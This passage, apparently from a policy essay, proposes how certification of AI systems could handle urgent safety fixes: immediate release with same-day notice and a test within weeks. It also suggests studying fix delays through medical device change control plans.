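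Exempting anything a developer calls a safety fix would also be risky, because a fix can cause harm elsewhere. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide methods might also stop it from telling people where to get help. A better rule would let developers release urgent fixes immediately, but require them to notify the certification body the same day and pass a test within, say, four weeks. Meanwhile, the register would show that the new version was awaiting assessment. If that version failed, restoring the old one would bring back the original fault, so the body would have to judge which version was less harmful while the developer prepared another fix.

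Nobody seems to have measured how often certification delays fixes to AI systems. Medical devices would be a good place to start, since some manufacturers have change control plans and others do not. Researchers could compare how long each group takes to release a fix after discovering a fault, and which group's devices are recalled more often afterwards. To limit selection effects, they should also compare each manufacturer's record before and after it adopted a plan.
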